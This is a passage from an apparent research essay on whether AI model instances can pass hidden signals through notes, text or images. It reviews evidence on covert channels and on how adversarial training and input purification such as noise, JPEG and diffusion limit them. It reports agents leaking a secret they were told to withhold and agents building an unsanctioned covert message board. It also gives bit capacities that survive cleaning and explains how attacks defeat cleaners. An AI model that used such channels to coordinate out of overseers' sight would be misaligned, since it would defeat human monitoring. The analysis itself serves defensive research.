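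The researchers concluded that a person could in principle recover the signal in prose but not in numbers. The evidence is indirect, because the persona score measures a model and doesn't test human readers. A different direction might also have worked for numbers, since the steering vectors of Blank and colleagues mattered there.

In these tests, prose also worked better between models than numbers did. Prose passed the preference from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, and prose from a Gemma teacher influenced an OLMo student. Numbers did not pass the preference between the two Qwen models. Shah and colleagues describe influence through numbers as less portable across model families, but this test used two sizes of one family. They treat the failure as a null result, since transfer through numbers might not be possible between this pair at all.

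All these comparisons between prose and numbers involved fine-tuning, but Shah and colleagues studied two other routes. One was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and trains to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. This passed a habit of answering in Hindi from a Llama model to a smaller one, even after the researchers removed all Hindi tokens from the teacher's probabilities. With the most effective prompts, 83 percent of the student's answers to English questions were at least partly in Hindi. So a signal that never appears in readable text can pass between models of different sizes, at least when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities.

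Only the remaining route, in which the receiver just reads the carrier, matters for separate calls. Here the influence seemed to depend on meaning. In one test, a sender answered ordinary questions while secretly favouring risk, and a monitor that knew what to look for found nothing wrong. One answer, for example, compared a wildflower to a spark in a dry field. After reading ten such answers, Gemini models gave harmful or malicious replies to between 4.6 and 11.8 percent of unrelated questions, compared with almost none after reading ordinary answers. The persona score identified the most influential examples more reliably than the likelihood score, whereas the likelihood score had done better with numbers. The researchers concluded that people could usually trace this influence to framing, emphasis and word choice afterwards, even though monitors had missed it.

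The least readable signals in these experiments therefore reached the receiver only through training, not through anything like a notes file.

### What would make a hidden note worthwhile?

A model isn't rewarded during an ordinary call for helping a later call, but earlier training may have shaped how it writes notes, and researchers have begun to train that skill. *SUMONE* (2026) describes MemTrain, which trains an agent to manage its own memory partly by having it reconstruct masked names. SUMONE is a separate summariser, also trained by reconstruction, and the agent that later reads its summaries takes no part in the training.

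*MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to write summaries from which a second model, which stays fixed, answers multiple-choice questions. A correct answer scores 1, "not enough information" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1/3. With four options, a random guess scores ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 on average, so a summary helps only if the reader gets information from it. The scoring rule alone doesn't require that a person could get the same information from the summary. However, the reader can't learn a new code, so the writer would have to find wording the reader already responds to.

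Some image generators are trained in a way that is even closer to CycleGAN. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) trains models that can both interpret and create images. It rewards a generated image according to how well the same model can answer questions about it and write a caption that matches the original request. It also limits how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. *UniCorn* (2026) includes a related test, in which a model draws a picture from an instruction and then answers questions about the instruction from the picture. An outside judge scores the answers, so a model that hides the instruction in faint pixel patterns could score as well as one that draws it properly.

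Developers would probably recreate CycleGAN's conditions if they rewarded a model for what a later call recovers from its notes or images and checked only whether those looked normal. This is an inference, and language models may behave differently. Questions and captions also require much less detail than rebuilding a photograph, so a generator can often earn the reward just by drawing what was asked.

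### Direct tests of the incentive

The most direct test comes from the pair of language models that translates activations into English and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the reconstructed activations by the share of variation they explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Training raised the score from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. To test whether hidden coding was responsible, they altered the English explanations in ways that kept the meaning, such as paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the reconstructor had relied on exact wording or order, the score should have collapsed.

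Condensing the explanations into two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but this also removed ordinary content. The tests are therefore good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't rule out a code in the choice of claims, because a false claim that stands for something else would still be there after translation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes the pair of models, mentioned earlier, that began training with implausible explanations. To prepare these models, which were built on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers had Claude write deliberately false descriptions of passages. They prepared another pair with ordinary descriptions, then trained both pairs for reconstruction.

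| Starting descriptions | Plausible claims before training | Plausible claims after training | Final reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The scores may have been similar without any hidden channel, because the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A pair trained on only the final paragraph of each description reached 0.67. Or the false claims may have varied systematically with the passage, so that the reconstructor could learn what each one actually indicated. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it used a small model and a small set of texts.

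In another test, the researchers set up the verbalizer to end every explanation by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was always the same, so it gave the reconstructor no information and used up limited space. The reward evidently favoured text that the reconstructor could use, but did little to make that text true.

An incentive can also arise without any change to the weights. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of frontier agents began to pass on a secret that the sender had been told to withhold, but only after repeated rounds with feedback on a shared score. A receiver without that history did little better than guessing. Two sessions linked only by a notes file would usually lack such a history, unless the notes preserved it.

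### What models do unasked

The evidence weakens quickly as the experiments get closer to ordinary use. Models can respond to subtle cues that researchers have selected, and when told to love a word, they can write prompts that sway their copies more than they sway other models. Dineen and colleagues' agents leaked the secret without being asked, but the experiment rewarded them for doing so. None of these studies found a model hiding a message for a later call during normal work.

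Agents have communicated on their own initiative outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The board was a covert channel, which the agents had set up in a cache meant for software packages, but the messages that the independent evaluator METR quotes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) are in abbreviated English that a person can read.

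## Does adversarial training close the channel?

Developers can try to close a hidden channel before a model uses it. Adversarial training is an obvious candidate because it makes a network's answers less sensitive to faint changes in the input. If a receiver no longer responds to such changes, a sender can't use them to reach it. But researchers developed the method to defend against changes that attackers make to cause mistakes, whereas a sender's changes would help the receiver succeed.

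### Training on the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a contest between two searches:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The inner search is the attacker's search for the most damaging change δ. The outer search looks for weights θ that keep even this worst loss low. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 out of 255, one training step went like this:

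1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change within the budget to each. Suppose one pixel value goes from 120 to 123.
2. Attack the images with seven steps of projected gradient descent, each moving every value by 2 levels. The example might climb to 128, the edge of its budget.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.

A theorem by John Danskin justifies the last step. It implies that the weight change that most reduces the loss on the current worst-case images also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The resulting network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8 percent of attacked ones. An ordinary network of the same design scored 95.2 percent on unaltered images, but attacks of this size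 usually reduce such a network's accuracy to nearly zero.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues used a single large step instead of seven small ones, the network overfitted to a narrow set of changes and had no resistance to the stronger attack. Researchers call this label leaking, because the attack uses the correct label to calculate each change and the change can reveal that label. Training with a weak attack may therefore teach a network to read a faint signal instead of ignoring it.

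### What happens to a fragile feature

Ilyas and colleagues worked out how adversarial training affects features in an artificial problem with two classes. The points in one class are centred on μ and those in the other on −μ. Both classes have the same covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the points spread around their centre. The best classifier calculates the score xᵀΣ⁻¹μ for a point x and chooses the class by the score's sign. If the directions vary independently, each direction's weight in the score is the component of μ in that direction divided by the variance. A direction in which the class centres barely differ can therefore get a very large weight if the points vary little enough in that direction.

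An adversary then moves each point a typical distance ε to make it look as unlikely as possible for its class. Training against this adversary leaves the learned centres where they were but replaces the learned covariance with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

Here I is the identity matrix, which describes an equal spread in every direction. With no adversary, 1/λ is zero and the formula reduces to Σ. As the adversary's budget grows, 1/λ increases and the learned covariance blends with the identity, so the classifier behaves as if the fragile directions were much noisier than they are.

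Suppose that in a sturdy direction the class centres are at +1 and −1 and the variance is 1, while in a fragile direction they are at +0.1 and −0.1 and the variance is 0.0025. Ordinary training gives the sturdy direction a weight of 1 and the fragile one a weight of 40. Adversarial training with a budget of about 0.3 (1/λ = 0.1) changes these weights to 0.84 and 0.85. With the ordinary weights, a shift of 0.2 in the fragile direction moves the positive class's average score from 5 to −3, reversing the answer. With the new weights, the same shift moves it only from 0.92 to 0.75. However, accuracy on unaltered points falls from 98.7 to 86.4 percent because the fragile direction was informative.

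Adversarial training also makes the changes that most affect the classifier more like the real difference between the classes. In this example, the angle between the two falls from 83 to 40 degrees. This would help a human reviewer, because any signal that still got through would be more like something they could see.

However, the fragile direction's weight never reaches zero. The shift of 0.2 no longer changes the class, but it still changes the score, so a later step that received the exact score could detect it. Similarly, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that adversarial training roughly halved the average interference between features in small test networks but didn't remove it.

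### What success would guarantee

If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no allowed change alters the network's answer:

C(x + δ) = C(x) for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A sender restricted to such changes could then convey nothing through the answer. This guarantee applies only to the answer on the trained task, to changes within the budget, and to images on which the training succeeded.

The budget also determines how much two pictures must differ to carry different messages. A receiver that meets the condition everywhere can give two pictures different answers only if at least one pixel value differs by more than 2ε. Otherwise, a picture halfway between them would be within ε of both, and the receiver would have to give it both answers. With a budget of 8, at least one pixel value must differ by 17 levels or more. That rules out any message spread over the whole image in changes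 of 8 levels or less, but not a change of 17 levels in a single pixel, which hardly anyone would notice. An image classifier is unlikely to base its answer on one pixel, but the guarantee doesn't prevent it.

### Changes outside the budget

Mądry and colleagues found with handwritten digits that a model's accuracy can collapse when an attack makes changes only slightly larger than those used in training. Other kinds of change can also get past the defence. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When only the worst attack was counted each time, the models did worse than random guessing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that colour shifts that preserve brightness can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 percent, and that small rotations can also fool leading models.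 A person would see that a picture had turned slightly greener but would have no reason to suspect that it carried a message.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers on images made without a perturbation budget. They paired four leading ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4 out of 255. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave the picture different labels, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants at least 85 percent of the time, but matched each classifier's label only about half the time.

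That last result overstates the problem. When two classifiers disagree about every picture, only one can match a person's choice, so their average agreement with people has to be 50 percent. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Robust networks therefore still respond to something in these pictures that people don't, or weigh it differently. A sender could exploit this with a picture that people see as a dog and the receiver classifies as a lion. But the search program tried up to 11,000 candidate images in each run, so a model would need similar tools or some shortcut to make such pictures.

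### Other tasks and hidden layers

A network may give stable answers to one question and unstable answers to another. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested this with CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that a computer can compare with text. Many models that handle both images and text use CLIP or a similar network to encode images. One version had been adversarially trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, with a budget of 4 out of 255. The researchers attacked it with the same budget on ImageNet and on image collections it hadn't trained on.

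| Task | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes (trained) | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| Types of flower | 38.4% | 12.4% |
| Models of car | 37.9% | 8.4% |
| Types of aircraft | 11.8% | 2.1% |

The encoder kept 59 percent of its accuracy on the trained task but only 22 percent on cars. So a sender might not be able to make the receiver mistake a car for a dog, but might still signal by changing which model of car the receiver reports.

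Even if the answer doesn't change, the layers that lead to it may still respond to the signal. In the two-class example, the signal changed the score without changing the class. In a large network, thousands of numbers in each layer could change in ways that cancel out before the answer. These changes matter only if the receiver passes on more than its answer, but developers often reuse hidden layers, for instance by feeding an image encoder's output to a language model. The added model might then detect a signal that didn't affect the original answer.

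Schlarmann and colleagues dealt with this more directly in their own method, which trains the encoder's whole output to stay put:

loss = max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original. If this loss reached zero, no system using the encoder's output could detect an allowed change to an image, whatever the task. In practice the loss stays above zero. This encoder scored 63.8 percent on unaltered images of cars but 12.7 percent under attack.

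Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how far an attack moved the image features that reach a language model. The cosine similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 with ordinary CLIP to about 0.95 with their best robust model. But two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 still differ by about a third of that length. It is unknown how much a receiver could read from this difference, because the attack was designed to spoil the model's answers rather than convey information.

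### The best networks and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table's first two rows describe the most robust network for each set of images.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Best ordinary network, unaltered images | 99.5% | 91.0% |
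| Average accuracy lost by robust networks, compared with similar designs | 7.6 points | 8.5 points |

The last row better measures how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs and more training data. Robust accuracy has risen a lot since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8 percent, although the newest entry on the leaderboard Bunzel used dates from 2024. The highest achievable robust accuracy may be below 100 percent. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90 percent as networks and datasets grew, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

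Attacks still make both record holders misclassify about one in five of the images they would otherwise classify correctly. A sender that can find out which images the receiver is still sensitive to can use only those, leaving an image unaltered to send 0 and altering it to send 1. Average robustness on random images therefore overstates the protection against a sender that knows the receiver well. A copy with the same weights is a good stand-in for the receiver, so a sender could use one to find these images.

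### An adversary and a sender want different things

The two searches have different goals. If R is the receiver, y the correct answer and m the message, then

adversary: find the δ that maximises L_task(R(x + δ), y)

sender: find the δ that minimises L_message(R(x + δ), m)

Adversarial training defends against the first search. It blocks the second only where reading the message would also disturb the answer to the task.

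The receiver's own training matters even more. Adversarial training rewards a receiver for ignoring faint changes, whereas CycleGAN's training rewarded the second generator for reading them. If a developer applied both kinds of training at once, the outcome would depend on how much weight each had, and on whether the sender could move its signal outside the budget. (The extra discriminator that Bashkirova and colleagues added to CycleGAN is adversarial training in another sense, since nobody trained the receiver on worst-case changes.)

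Research on watermarks, hidden marks that identify where an image came from, shows what happens when sender and receiver cooperate. *HiDDeN* (2018) starts from the idea that if small changes can fool a network, a network should also be able to extract information from them. It trains an encoder to hide a string of bits in an image and a decoder to recover it after simulated damage such as JPEG compression, so the pair learns to hide the bits where they will survive. According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), training with simulated damage is still the most common way to make such watermarks robust.

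Later systems replaced the fixed list of distortions with the worst distortion the training could find. Their objective has the same form as Mądry and colleagues':

min over S and R of the average of [max over δ of L_message(R(S(x, m) + δ), m)]

Training against worst-case changes can weaken a hidden channel when the loss rewards predicting the correct label, but it can also strengthen one when the loss rewards recovering the message. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) describes a system trained this way to hide messages in images, which survived noise better but did worse against cropping and blurring. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the system beat HiDDeN on changes of colour and size that were not part of its training.

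Another kind of adversarial training makes a channel harder to find. In *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training* (2017), a sender and receiver train together against a third network that learns to detect whether an image contains a message.

A cooperating sender can get a message through even to a receiver that ignores most changes to an image. *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a small, untrained decoder with random weights, which averages neighbouring pixels and is designed to be insensitive to blur, noise and compression. The researchers adjusted the pixels of each of 1,000 images until the decoder output the 36 bits they wanted. It recovered every bit from the finished images, whose pixel values had changed by only about 3 levels out of 255. But adversarial training specifically targets carefully chosen changes like these, so an adversarially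 trained receiver would be harder to reach than this decoder.

### The nearest thing to a before-and-after test

No published experiment appears to have measured how much hidden information a cooperating sender can pass to a receiver before and after adversarial training. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but with an attacker instead of a cooperating sender. They tried to make LLaVA, an open model that describes images, produce six chosen sentences, such as "Sell your stocks" followed by a warning about crashing markets. For each sentence, they altered 25 photographs in up to 10,000 small steps and counted a success only if LLaVA's description contained the exact sentence.

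Adversarial training almost entirely stopped the attacked photographs from carrying whole sentences that a person looking at them would miss. With the original image encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 cases at budgets of 2 and 4 out of 255. With the encoders adversarially trained at 4 out of 255, it never succeeded. When the researchers trained their own encoder at 2 out of 255 and attacked it at 4, the attack succeeded in 3 of the 150 cases.

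Adversarial training didn't stop the pixels from influencing the model, though. In a separate test, an attack that changed pixel values by at most 4 out of 255, and aimed only to spoil the description, lowered a standard caption score from 102.4 to 40.9, even with the researchers' most robust encoder. A sender that needs to send only one bit could use the difference between a good description and a bad one. A test that requires an exact sentence would miss this kind of signal.

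Malik and colleagues repeated the sentence attack with a budget of 8 out of 255, and it largely succeeded again against the method of Schlarmann and colleagues. Malik and colleagues' own models, built on an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and text, suppressed it. The table shows these models' average scores under an attack with the same budget that tried only to make their answers worse. Higher scores are better.

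| LLaVA with | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, plus adversarial training of the language part | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
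| Ordinary encoder, plus adversarial training of the language part | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

The last row suggests that a developer can't repair a fragile encoder by training only the parts after it. In the third and fourth rows, large-scale training made the model much more robust with little loss on ordinary images, which is encouraging, but attacks still cut the best model's caption score by about half. These were also small open models, with language models of about 7 billion parameters, and neither group tested a leading commercial system.

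Progress with text is harder to judge. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites evidence that larger language models aren't consistently more robust, unlike larger image classifiers. Text also has no obvious limit on the size of the changes to train against. To remove signals in the wording, a developer would have to train the receiver to respond the same way to every paraphrase of a note, which allows much more variation than a limit of 8 brightness levels. But some differences in wording matter to the task, and a receiver trained to ignore all of them would misread its instructions.

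### Traits passed through training data

Adversarial training limits how much a network's outputs change when its input changes, but subliminal learning depends on how they change when the weights change. A student that had already been adversarially trained could still meet the conditions of Cloud and colleagues' proof, as long as its teacher started from the same weights.

Adversarial training also has no clean version of the data to defend, because the signal is part of the teacher's numbers, which the student has to learn. An adversary that changed the numbers enough to destroy the signal would also change what the student is being taught.

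Images with faint patterns are a partial exception. Suppose a developer adversarially trained a student on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs, using perturbations at least as large as the alterations already in them. Each training step could then overwrite the faint traces of a cat in a picture of a ship, and the student would probably learn little from those traces. But if a fixed rule labelled every ship a cat, the student would learn to call ships cats. Rebuilding the dataset from a robust network's features wouldn't fully close the channel either, because some non-robust features survive.

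## Does cleaning the input close the channel?

A developer who can't make the receiver ignore hidden signals can try to remove them from the carrier. Input purification alters an image or text before a model reads it, to remove anything hidden while keeping the useful content. It doesn't require retraining, and one cleaner can protect many receivers. In the earlier example of a retouched product photograph, the software would clean the picture after one session saves it and before the next opens it.

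Cleaning methods differ in how much of the carrier they replace. The mildest add a little noise, while the most drastic discard the carrier and make a new one from a description of it.

### How much gets through noise

The simplest cleaner adds a random number to every pixel value. The receiver then can't tell whether the sender or the noise made a particular value one level higher. But noise averages out over many values, so a message spread across the whole image can survive. A formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gives the most that any code can carry:

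bits per value = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Power is the average of the squared changes. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If the sender changes each value by about 1 level, the signal power is about 1. Noise of 3 levels has a power of 9, and the formula gives ½ log₂(1 + 1/9) = 0.076 bits per value.

| Typical size of noise | Bits per value | Bits in the whole image |
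|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 0.076 | 14,900 |
| 10 levels | 0.0072 | 1,400 |
| 30 levels | 0.0008 | 160 |

The capacity in the first row is enough for about 300 words of English, and the capacity in the second is enough for about 30. When the noise is much stronger than the signal, making the noise ten times larger divides the capacity by a hundred, but the capacity never reaches zero. The noise would need a typical size of about 377 levels to bring the capacity below one bit, and the whole range is only 0 to 255.

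These figures are upper limits. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve, that it affects every value independently, and that nothing clips or rounds the result. They also assume that the sender and receiver share a nearly perfect code and that the picture itself does not interfere with the signal. Two copies of a model with an accidental code would do far worse, but a sender can get more through by making larger changes. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the formula allows half a bit per value, or about 98,000 bits in total.

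Noise might seem a clumsy way to remove a message. Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, worked out what the cleverest remover could do. They described a contest in which the hider may change the carrier by an average squared amount of at most D₁. The remover knows the hiding method, but not the secret key that the sender and receiver share, and may change the carrier by at most D₂. The capacity is

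max over hiding methods of [min over removal methods of the bits per value that the receiver can recover]

If the carrier's values are normally distributed and vary by much more than either side is allowed to change them, the answer is close to ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂). The remover's best strategy is then to add normally distributed noise and rescale the result. The receiver doesn't need a copy of the original carrier.

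For two copies of a model, the shared weights could serve as the key, so a cleaner built on the same model might have the key too. Real pictures are also much more structured than the carriers in this result. A remover with a model of what pictures normally look like can change many pixel values by large amounts without a viewer noticing, as the stronger cleaners do. This gives it a larger D₂.

### Rounding, blurring and denoising

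Rounding erases some small differences between values and enlarges others. If a cleaner rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 8, then 120 and 121 both become 120. But 123 becomes 120 and 125 becomes 128, so a difference of 2 becomes a difference of 8. A sender with access to the rounding rule can put its signal in values near the points where rounding switches from one multiple to the next. Adding random noise before rounding makes this harder.

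JPEG compression rounds more selectively. It divides the picture into small blocks, describes each as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the finest patterns most heavily. A low-pass filter removes the finest patterns. Either can destroy a fine texture like CycleGAN's, but a sender can use broader patterns instead. If a filter replaces every block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average, the image still has 12,288 independent values, and a sender that raises a whole block by one level changes its average by exactly one level.

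A learned denoiser can keep sharp edges that a filter would blur, because it has learned how edges usually look. But it removes only what resembles the noise it was trained on, and some of a hidden signal can remain, as the tests on image translators showed.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several cleaners affect unaltered pictures. Averaging, blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, whereas cleaners based on diffusion models change them substantially. The paper also finds that cleaning seldom undoes an attacker's change and more often weakens it or pushes it in another direction.

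### Adding noise and painting over it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures one small step at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a cleaner, which they called DiffPure. It has two stages, given here in the notation of Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*:

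1. Add noise for t steps, which amounts to a single calculation: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε
2. Remove the noise by repeating this step from s = t down to s = 1:

xₛ₋₁ = (1/√αₛ) · [xₛ − (1 − αₛ)/√(1 − ᾱₛ) · ε̂(xₛ, s)] + σₛz

Here x is the picture, with pixel values rescaled from −1 to 1, and ε is random noise. The number αₛ is the share of the picture's power that survives step s, and ᾱₛ is the share that survives all steps up to s. The network's estimate of the noise is ε̂, and z is a little fresh noise of size σₛ.

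At the strength that Nie and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, ᾱ is about 0.9, so the noise has a size of √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3 relative to the picture, or about 42 brightness levels. By Shannon's formula, this would leave at most about 80 bits of the one-level signal in a 256-by-256 image, while a signal that used a full budget of 8 levels could keep about 4,900 bits. The second stage repairs the picture with plausible detail, but it can't restore any part of the message that the noise erased because it adds no information about the message.

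Nie and colleagues proved that, as a diffusion model adds noise, altered and unaltered pictures become statistically harder to tell apart. But the noise obscures what the picture shows. When they increased the noise slightly in one test, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 77.4 to 81.4 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.0 to 89.0 percent. They also noted that the process is slow and can't defend against changes in colour. A sender could therefore signal with a slight tint.

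Liu and Wei found that cleaning an attacked picture with a diffusion model moved it further from the original, because the model generated a new version of the picture instead of restoring the old one. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed pixel values by at most 8 levels, but after cleaning, the largest difference from the original was about 81 levels. The total distance from the original more than tripled, and a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

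Most of this repainting is random. When Liu and Wei cleaned slightly different versions of one picture many times, randomness in the model affected the result about 170 times as much as the differences between the versions did. That much variation would make a faint signal hard to find.

If the model makes the same random choices every time, much of this protection disappears. Small differences between pictures then shrink only to about a quarter of their size. When the attacker knew the random choices in advance, accuracy under attack fell from 71.9 to 23.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7 to 29.5 percent on ImageNet. A developer using such a cleaner should therefore draw new random numbers for every picture and keep them from the sender.

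### Scores that did not last

DiffPure seemed at first to outperform adversarial training. Against attacks with a budget of 8 out of 255, it kept 70.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.2 percent for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. But to get past the cleaner, an attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the answer through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. To avoid this, Nie and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut that turned out to be inaccurate.

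Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated the attack through a shortened version of the denoising process, and accuracy fell to 46.8 percent. *ADBM* (2024) presents another attack with a similar result. Liu and Wei also cite another group's test in which the attacker knew the cleaner's random choices.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
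|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Attacker knows the random choices | 16.8% |

Other cleaners did even worse when Lee and Kim tested them. Accuracy dropped from 75.6 to 24.1 percent with GDMP, a second diffusion method, and from 47.2 percent to zero with DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on a diffusion cleaner, which ran for two days on two powerful processors, lowered accuracy from 70.7 percent to an average of 28.1 percent, and to 14.1 percent when the researchers counted the worst outcome for each image.

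Attackers can also make broad, smooth changes, which a diffusion model is less likely to treat as noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that such an attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion cleaners to 0.0 percent, although the test used only 64 images. The paper's own cleaning method held up much better.

These tests show that changes designed to survive the cleaner can get through and affect the receiver. They don't measure how many bits could get through, because the attacker only had to cause a mistake. As with other attacks, a model would need search tools or suitable training to make such changes itself.

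### Starting again from a description

The most drastic cleaner has one model describe the picture in words and another draw a new picture from the description. The pixels never reach the receiver, so any message must pass through the words:

I(message; new picture) ≤ I(message; description) ≤ H(description)

A description of 50 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, can carry at most 50 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 664 bits. Real descriptions carry far fewer, because grammar and the contents of the picture determine most of the words.

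The model that writes the description still has to look at the carrier, and it may respond to the hidden signal. In the attack described earlier, altered photographs made LLaVA write a chosen sentence about selling stocks. A copy of the receiver would be a poor describer because it would respond to the same quirks. A separate, adversarially trained model would be safer.

Rebuilding also loses the most detail. A new picture of "a blue ceramic mug on a wooden table" will show a blue mug, but not the one for sale. If the next session needs the actual product photograph, the developer can't use this method.

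### What survives when someone tries to erase it

Invisible watermarks provide better evidence about hidden messages than attacks on classifiers do, because the sender and receiver cooperate and researchers can count how many bits survive. Researchers usually treat removing a watermark as an attack, because its owner wants it to stay, but a developer trying to close a covert channel would want the removal to succeed.

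Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked pictures and then reconstructed them with a generative model. They tested four kinds of watermark, and the method removed three of them from more than 99 percent of pictures. Those three typically changed pixel values by 2 to 3 levels. The fourth, StegaStamp, changed them by nearly 10, and only a diffusion model with a lot of noise could remove it. This fits the capacity formula, since a stronger signal needs stronger noise to remove it.

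They also proved a limit on any possible detector:

share of marks missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate) − LΔ/σ)

Δ is the total distance the watermark moved the picture, and σ is the size of the noise added to each number. L measures how much the representation that receives the noise stretches or shrinks that distance, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. In one of the paper's examples, L is 1 and σ is 1.16 times Δ. A detector that raises a false alarm for 1 percent of unmarked pictures must then miss at least Φ(2.33 − 0.86), or about 93 percent, of the marked ones.

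The guarantee is weak for a signal spread over a whole picture, because Δ combines the changes to all the values. A one-level change to each of 196,608 values gives a Δ of √196,608, or about 443 levels. Adding noise to the pixels would then require a σ of more than 500 levels for the same guarantee. In practice, much less noise defeats many watermarks, partly because their decoders are far worse than the best possible detector, but another hidden signal might have a better decoder.

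A watermark that counts as removed can still carry information. Zhao and colleagues counted a 32-bit watermark as present only if the decoder recovered at least 23 bits correctly. If a decoder reliably recovers 22 of the 32 bits without knowing which are wrong, the watermark counts as removed, but it could still carry about 3 bits with a suitable code. Three bits are little use for proving who owns a picture, but a model could use them to signal to another instance which of eight plans to follow.

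Removal has continued to improve. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks in a contest where entrants didn't know which methods had produced them. They sorted the pictures by visible traces and cleaned each group with a diffusion model, guided by captions from ChatGPT. Moving the picture sideways by 7 pixels was enough to remove one known type of mark.

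Their work on StegaStamp shows that restoring detail can also restore some of the signal. A network trained to remove this mark also damaged the picture, with a typical pixel error of about 20 levels. Repairing the details, colours and contrast cut the error to about 10 levels. But in the part of the contest that included StegaStamp, the share of marks organisers could still detect rose from 2.3 to 3.7 percent.

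Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Vanishing Watermarks* that diffusion editing reduced recovery of three robust watermarks to nearly zero. They also argue that the information remaining about any hidden message approaches zero as diffusion gets stronger. However, this limit applies when the process has run so far that the output no longer depends on the original picture, so the useful content is gone too.

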